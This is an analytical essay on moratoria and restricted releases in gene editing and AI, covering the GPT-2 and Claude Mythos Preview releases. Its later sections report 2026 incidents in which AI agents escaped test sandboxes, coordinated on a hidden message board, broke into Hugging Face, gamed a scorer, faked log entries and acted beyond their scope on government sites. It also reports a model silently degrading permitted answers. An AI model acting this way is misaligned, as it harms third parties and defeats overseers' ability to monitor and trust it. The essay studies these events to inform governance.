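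The most recent call, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), came from an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and two scientific societies. They wrote that current methods could not make heritable editing safe. Bruce Levine, a cancer gene therapy researcher, said that the field lacked the tools to do so "now and for at least the next 10 years", which at least ties the moratorium's length to a forecast. The organisations also saw no compelling medical need, since doctors can increasingly treat genetic disease by editing cells that patients do not pass on. If so, waiting would do patients little harm. The organisations wanted stronger legal bans and wanted institutions to deny money, academic rewards and equipment to anyone who went ahead. The declaration has no legal force, as BioNews notes in *International call for moratorium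 on genome editing of the human germline*.

Many of the Alliance's 400-odd members develop those other treatments and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against genetic medicine. The organisations acknowledged this risk when they warned that premature use could damage the credibility of the whole field. Readers in 2025 could therefore take this interest into account, unlike readers of the 1974 letter, who did not know about the patent application.

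In November 2025, after news of commercial efforts to edit embryos, the three organisations reaffirmed their position and added conditions. According to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), heritable editing must stay off-limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical reason and safety data covering several generations. Some of that data would have to come from monkeys or other primates, which take years to mature. The studies could therefore easily outlast the ten-year moratorium, and the November wording suggests that the halt would then continue. The organisations also conceded that it would remain uncertain whether primate results apply to humans, a problem Guttinger had identified.

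### Three requests about AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI developer to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. They feared widespread propaganda, the loss of jobs and, eventually, machines that people could not control. They cited academic papers and the developers' own warnings as evidence, and pointed to the restraint on heritable editing and gain-of-function research as proof that society can pause a dangerous technology.

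During the pause, developers and independent experts were supposed to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The signatories did not specify what should happen if the rules weren't ready after six months. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the prominent researchers who signed. Few heads of AI companies signed, but Elon Musk did. No leading developer paused in response, and within months Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

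The institute's statement of October 2025 concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. It was much shorter, and instead of a six-month pause, the signatories wanted a prohibition until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The harms they named ranged from economic redundancy to human extinction. They cited leading companies' stated intention to build superintelligence, but no experiment or incident. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also signed. No major government adopted the prohibition.

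Both conditions resemble those of 2015, and Guttinger's objection seems to apply to the scientific one. Researchers can study weaker models safely, but they may not agree that a superintelligence is controllable until they have seen one. Containing one for study would also be harder than containing an embryo. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A supporter of the prohibition can accept all this and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, while an opponent will call the prohibition a permanent ban presented as a temporary one. The signatories would have made their case clearer by saying whether they meant the ban to be permanent.

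"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by employees of the companies building frontier AI, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. By that evening it had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and estimates that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's had signed, though a much larger share of the best-known employees had.

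The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because they thought society might need "the option to buy time", they asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) missed that distinction, while The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed it out.

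The letter's only evidence is what the companies believe. When Anthropic endorsed it, the company cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on testimony, as they had with the ferret virus. But these witnesses knew what was happening inside the laboratories, and most of them probably stood to lose money from a slowdown. Some critics still suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. The letter was therefore more than a protest by staff against their employers. Altman also said that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and by September Amodei was arguing for pacing in his own essays.

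### How anyone would know that the public had agreed

Two of the six calls, those of 2015 and 2025, make a halt depend on public agreement without describing how to recognise it. The 2019 signatories named a nation as the relevant public but did not describe how to recognise its agreement either. The article *Human genome editing* accepts that universal consensus may well be unattainable on questions such as the moral status of embryos. It argues that this should not derail the process, and that people should instead have the opportunity to take part and be heard.

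Hearing everyone's objections is a reasonable aim for a public debate but a weak condition for ending a halt, because officials can hear them and go ahead regardless. Supporters of the 2015 wording can also answer that "broad" never meant unanimous. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, written by the organisers of a Dutch public dialogue, rejects both unanimity and a simple majority as the dialogue's goal, but insists that the public still discuss whether to edit embryos at all.

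They had reason to insist, because by their account international reports after 2015 had gradually stopped emphasising consensus and turned to the rules under which heritable editing might be acceptable. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts that the German Ethics Council saw a similar shift in opinion on safety, from ruling out heritable editing until the risks were known to allowing it once they were. The two positions are almost logically equivalent, but the second shifts the burden of persuasion. Experts had begun to ask a different question without anyone having shown that the public agreed, and the same could happen to "strong public buy-in".

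A better condition would specify a procedure. In *Governing with public engagement*, Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues (2024) found that policy reports uniformly call for public engagement but give little detail about how to do it. They held four forums in the United States with 150 people in total. Participants wanted to prioritize treating and preventing disease, and worried about cost, unintended effects and rogue scientists. Many wanted democratic representation in the decisions, but some preferred to leave them to qualified experts.

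France has a more definite rule, which requires a public debate before any reform on ethical questions raised by advances in biology and medicine. Anyone can check whether a debate took place. A legislative vote would be even easier to check and would settle the matter, at least for one country. But with either a debate or a vote, a majority might still refuse a treatment to a few families who badly need it, or accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

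### Objections to the AI letters

The 2023 signatories asked for a public and verifiable pause, but they had not worked out how to verify one, and doing so would have been hard. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders did not know exactly where the limit was. Nor can a developer be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. In 2026 the signatories conceded that the world lacks the tools to pace development and asked for help in making them.

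The letter concedes the point but, as the policy analyst Tim Fist observed, does not specify what form an intervention would take. Mowshowitz thinks that adding such details would have been a serious mistake, because people who disagree about when to act and how far to go can still agree to prepare. He also defends the word "pace" on the grounds that "stop" would have lost many signatories, and he is probably right about that. But more people will sign a request when it commits them to less, which matters when judging the letter by its signatures.

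Opponents of a halt also say that it helps rival companies or countries. They think λ, the share of the benefit lost in the earlier sum because others continue, is high. For heritable editing it may be fairly low, because the first person at risk is the edited child, and a national ban protects children in that country even if clinics abroad carry on. A dangerous AI model, however, could harm people anywhere. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down, but each loses by slowing alone. It notes that American laboratories and policymakers fear ceding the lead to China, and that about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to AI.

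The 2023 signatories had tried to address the objection about rivals by asking all developers to stop at once, with governments stepping in if they did not. The 2026 signatories treated competition as the main problem. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, so they wanted an international effort. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Geoff Penington, another signatory at OpenAI, warned that coordination between companies would raise antitrust issues. The 2026 letter answers the objection about rivals better than the 2023 letter did, but it gives no evidence that China would take part, and its request is directed only at the US government.

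Some of the sharpest criticism in 2023 came from people who also distrusted AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of powerful future minds distracted from the exploitation of workers, discrimination and concentration of power already happening. The 2023 signatories could reply that their letter also listed propaganda and lost jobs among the harms, and that independent audits would help with both present and future harms. The 2026 letter, which is about automated AI research, does not address the objection and mentions neither workers nor discrimination. The break-in at Hugging Face was a present harm with an identifiable victim, but the 2026 signatories left it out.

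Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the signatories had been too mild. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, and who announce that it "could help create dramatically better commutes". Soares wanted them to write that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He was also suspicious of the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean today's security failures to a reader and human extinction to a signatory. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thinks it was the right choice.

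The signatories also differ on how they would use the tools they asked for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who signed under the name @viemccoy opposes stopping and promised to fight to ensure that "we don't pause forever".

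## Models withheld from general release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also finish a model and then limit who may use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards. Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at breaking into software. Research continued at both companies, so these were restrictions rather than pauses. Sceptics suspected both companies of calling their models too dangerous to release as a form of advertising.

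### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of eight million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish a paper and a much smaller model but withhold the full model, the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It based this concern on the quality of the model's writing. On subjects that came up often on the web, such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI had no example of misuse and did not estimate how likely misuse was. It said it was not sure that withholding the model was right,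 called the decision an experiment, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to allow time for discussion and promised to discuss the subject again in six months. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. (Its early posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the smaller models.)

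| 2019 | Largest public version | Evidence OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Hand-picked samples and a list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model; the risk seemed much lower than for the full version |
| August | 774 million | In one survey group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
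| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it only slightly more credible than the August version; no strong evidence of misuse |

Someone had picked out some of the samples that readers saw in the August survey, so it measured a person working with GPT-2. OpenAI said the results made it more cautious, and that a partner's findings or misuse of the new version could still change its plan to release the rest. It had given the full model to researchers at four institutions. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had released a model of the full size. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases too. So λ, the share of a halt's benefit lost because others carry on, was lower than one would expect from how easy GPT-2 was to copy.

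OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). Much of the evidence it published that day suggested that release was risky. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. The case for release rested mainly on the lack of known misuse and on a Cornell survey in which people gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version.

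The comparison with the August version was fair, because OpenAI could not withdraw that version. But the same argument could justify a series of small steps that nobody would have approved as one large step. The lack of misuse was also weak reassurance, since would-be abusers had access only to the smaller versions. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August, and OpenAI said it was finishing the process partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

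Opinion was divided at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold GPT-2, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. The essay *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, which its author thought had received little careful attention.

### Who got Mythos Preview, and why

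Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access.

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected other developers' models to catch up soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before releasing a model of this class to everyone. This set a condition for ending the restriction, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work. According to the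 technical blogger Rathod (2026), Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction, so readers could not have predicted it from that policy.

Anthropic published far more specific evidence than OpenAI had. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. That search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later named the ability to build exploits as a primary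 reason for restricting the model.

Anthropic itself disclosed two facts that made the findings less alarming. The Firefox test left out several of the browser's normal defences, and an old flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the video software FFmpeg would have been hard to use in an attack. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

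It withheld details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

### How a hash commits a company to a claim

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld documents so that readers could later check that the documents hadn't been changed. The hash function it used, SHA-3-224, turns a file of any length into a 224-bit string, which Anthropic printed as 56 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one.

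When Anthropic has a report on an unfixed flaw, it publishes only the report's SHA-3 hash. Once users are safe, it publishes the report, and anyone can compute the hash and check whether it matches the one published earlier.

A hacker who has h cannot feasibly work backwards to an unpredictable D, since finding a matching file by guesswork would take about 2²²⁴ attempts. This protects people who use the flawed software. Anthropic also cannot feasibly change its story by preparing two different files with the same hash and choosing later which to reveal, because finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, roughly a 5 followed by 33 zeros.

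Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever maintains the software. Its April post lists 15 hashes under short descriptions, such as a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic had not revealed any of the documents by mid-July, but the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement would have been 20 August.

A match proves that Anthropic had the file when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that Mythos Preview found it. Anthropic points out that the files could be empty. The method would have been little use for the H5N1 papers, because nobody doubted that they existed.

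Anthropic (2026) has since extended the method to a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. A company could abuse such a ledger by committing to many claims and revealing only the good ones. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries on the ledger with their dates. The dates are less reliable because they come from the company's records and can be earlier than the day a hash appeared, so a sceptic should trust only the date on which an outsider saved a copy.

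### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model in April and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

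Claude Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial systems. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. A newer version completed both simulations in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations in May were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on finding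 them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

In July Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halved the block size, a measure of how hard it is to recover a secret key, and withdrew the scheme from a U.S. standards competition (The Hacker News, 2026).

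Anthropic's claims about severity have held up less well. In April it reported that its contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model called 91.5 per cent high or critical, but the maintainers agreed with that label for only 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, and maintainers may play down problems in their own code, but the gap is large. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws while its ledger showed 202.

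### From restriction to release

The restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. On 2 June, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

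Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to approved users. Anthropic therefore kept its word about Mythos Preview while selling a successor that blocks the most dangerous uses.

Anthropic said that the safeguards had changed, 18 days after it had said that none were good enough. It had also said in its May update that a general release would follow "in the near future", so the work may have been nearly finished by then. But because Anthropic had set no threshold in April or May, outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether the new safeguards were sufficient.

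Most of the flaws remained unfixed. By 22 May maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. By 2 November they had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, about one in eight. Anthropic had restricted the model mainly to give defenders a head start, but it never made repairs a condition for ending the restriction. Much of the affected software is still exposed if someone defeats the safeguards.

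Tom's Hardware reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through a third party despite the restriction. The restriction also left defenders outside the chosen group with weaker models while the partners used the best one.

Fable 5 also gave worse answers to requests for help with certain AI research, without notifying users. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the model to notify users when it refuses a request or passes it to a weaker model. People cannot dispute a restriction they do not know about, so the original design failed as public justification even if the limit was sensible.

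In October Anthropic replaced membership of Project Glasswing with three levels of access for security professionals, a graded system like Asilomar's.

### Testing the advertising charge

Neither company's announcement contains the phrase "too dangerous to release". Journalists supplied it, for example in a picture caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Critics could say the same of OpenAI's later shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay to a training run.

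In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI was milder about GPT-2, telling MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

Publicity can't show whether a developer's warning is sincere or promotional, because either kind would attract it. Useful evidence is anything a cautious developer would be more likely to produce than a promoter. A promoter would avoid sacrificing much for caution, prefer not to let outsiders test the model, and keep its claims too vague to be proven wrong.

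GPT-2 is weak evidence of what it costs to withhold a model, because OpenAI was not selling it and so gave up hardly any revenue. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales, donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and offered up to $100 million in free use. The real cost of the free use was lower, since the $100 million is at Anthropic's own prices. The offer also promoted the model to some of the world's largest companies, which would later have to pay for it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic would benefit in another way, because the U.S. government could hardly exclude code that Claude had helped write once everyone's software contained repairs made with Claude.

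Both companies let outsiders test their models. Outside researchers confirmed that GPT-2 wrote convincingly and that extremists could adapt it, but they did not show that it was causing harm. The British tests and the withdrawal of HAWK are stronger evidence, because either could have embarrassed Anthropic.

The companies differed most in how specific their claims were. OpenAI said that people could misuse GPT-2, which no outcome could have refuted, because an absence of misuse might have meant that the caution had worked. Anthropic named flaws, counted exploits and published hashes with deadlines. Some of its severity ratings turned out to be too high, which at least shows that people could check them.

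On this evidence OpenAI's caution looks sincere, since it published its doubts and a good deal of evidence that was awkward for its own decision to release GPT-2. But its case that the model was dangerous was weak. Clark defended withholding the model on the grounds that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. That is a reasonable argument for withholding a model as practice, even if the model is not dangerous, and OpenAI had called the decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment from the start.

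The charge against Anthropic fails for the model's ability to build exploits, where several outside tests found a large advance. It has more force for the model's ability to find flaws, where Schneier's doubts partly match Epoch's. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he had also asked how many false alarms the model raises before anyone filters its output. Anthropic now reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. But the firms had reviewed only about one in six candidates, giving priority to the serious ones, and under Anthropic's method the model screens its own findings before anyone else sees them. The false-alarm rate before filtering is still unknown, and Anthropic could publish it without revealing any flaws.

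## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Withholding a model from the public does not address what it might do while the company is still building it. OpenAI halted parts of its research that summer and again in September. Each time, it had to justify both the pause and the restart, and it explained the pauses better.

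### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model shows that it has broken into software by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which can use tools and work through long tasks without supervision. It switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

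OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents talked on a message board they had improvised inside a shared software service. They also used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

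Three researchers from the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords, some internal data and four private code repositories. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

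OpenAI says one of the main causes of the attack was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to fool the scorer.

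### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI could have stopped earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service to communicate and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's account of the alert includes that advice but gives no reason for it.

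On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found a new way to exchange messages and a new way onto the internet.

That two-day stop had a fairly clear exit condition, which was to repair the known flaws. The stop failed because it addressed the software but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the message board and its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier. A rule requiring written reasons for continuing after such an alert might have brought what the responders knew to the leaders deciding whether to continue.

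### What OpenAI stopped

On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network led staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It had never intended to release that model. These steps contained an accident and needed little explanation. The danger came from one company's models and sandboxes, so λ, the share of a halt's benefit lost because others carry on, was close to zero.

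The later halts went further, partly because of a stronger model called Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily told the White House of the delay.

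The table applies the seven questions to three later decisions: the summer halts, a wider pause in September, and the shelving of a later version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Question | Summer halts | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it cover? | Two weeks of RL on models meant for release; the largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | The public release planned for October |
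| What harm? | Agents attacking other systems; criminals using Astra | Agents reaching the internet without permission | A model exceeding its authority |
| On what evidence? | A detailed incident report; tests of Astra | Incidents in training and on government websites | Internal tests |
| How certain? | "Cannot rule out" the highest level on 7 August; "believe" it by 1 September | No estimate reported | No estimate reported |
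| At whose cost? | OpenAI cites "great cost" but gives no total | OpenAI's researchers lost their best models for about a week | OpenAI loses sales; customers wait |
| What ends it? | More evidence that models behave as intended; new security requirements | Confidence in additional safeguards | Nothing reported |
| Who checks? | METR and Redwood examined the attack, not the restart | METR and Redwood looked for flaws in OpenAI's systems | Nobody reported |

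OpenAI explained the summer halts on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the attack and the early evidence about Astra. It had used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring. It described the pause in the past tense and gave its length but not its dates, so the public apparently learned the details only after the pause had ended.

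OpenAI's decision to pause RL needs a reason, because the attack happened in a test and not in training. OpenAI gave one a week later. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that sophisticated cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as the run went on. The training process had also rewarded some of the cheating. If RL was teaching models to behave this way, stopping only the test would have left the cause in place. No court had reason to review the decision, but an American court would probably find a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made.

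Two weeks seems a reasonable length for a pause to find out how far the problem extended, at least if the staff spent the time as OpenAI says they did. A critic could still call it excessive, because the agents had run without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI later repeated the test conditions with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Perhaps OpenAI needed only to add those safeguards to its internal tests. But the company was running tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold reduction might leave a few that attack something. It also has to remove some safeguards whenever it wants to know what a model could do without them.

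### The evidence for restarting

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks. On 18 August it said it would first use smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

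In one test described in the post, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken some part in the July attack, went for those targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission to act. It also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

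OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a perfect score on a recreation of the last incident is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. After the attack, the company had trained its models against the specific behaviour involved, and it warned that future incidents might be different. Its investigators had also seen agents reason about how a test would grade them, so a model might pass because it recognises the test, without being any safer in other situations.

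The evidence also concerned the wrong model, since OpenAI published it mainly to justify releasing Astra, whereas the large run was for future versions of Astra. On 19 July, an unreleased model from Astra's family had regained administrator access to the shared service, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI distinguishes this model from Astra because the two had different post-training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". This is a fair defence of Astra, but RL is part of post-training, so by the same reasoning Astra's good behaviour was weak evidence of how a model would behave after another large RL run.

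The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for staying in scope, among other qualities. It is unclear whether the training run restarted on 28 August produced GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision to shelve the model suggests that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, which supports the company's claim to take them seriously.

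Better monitoring gave OpenAI a stronger reason to restart. The company now monitors all RL training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas the 27 June test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

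OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim warrants some caution because the company had used its knowledge of the attack to improve its monitoring for such behaviour. The agents had also experimented with falsifying their records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained faked entries, though all on a small scale. A monitor that examines internal activity is probably harder to fool in this way than one that only reads transcripts.

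### Which incident led to the September pause

On 25 September, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference means running a trained model, so the halt was broader than the training pause described in headlines and also covered much of what OpenAI's own researchers did with those models.

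Accounts differ on what triggered the pause. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI made the decision a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to collect public Department of Education data. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The timing suggests a connection, but the incidents happened in the summer and don't explain why OpenAI would stop work in late September.

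The Press Trust of India, relying on OpenAI's own report, gave a different trigger. It said that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, a summary of a Channel NewsAsia story, gives a third date. It says that an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access on 2 September.

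The second and third accounts seem to describe the same event, and "2 September" may be "20 September" with a digit missing. The date attributed to OpenAI's report is the best supported. The difference matters because, if the earlier date is right, OpenAI carried on for more than three weeks before stopping.

### "Only when we are confident"

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to AsiaOne, and said it expected to have to pause again. Read literally, the condition requires only that additional safeguards exist, though OpenAI presumably meant that they must also be good enough. Even then, outsiders could not tell whether the company had met the condition, because the only test is OpenAI's own confidence.

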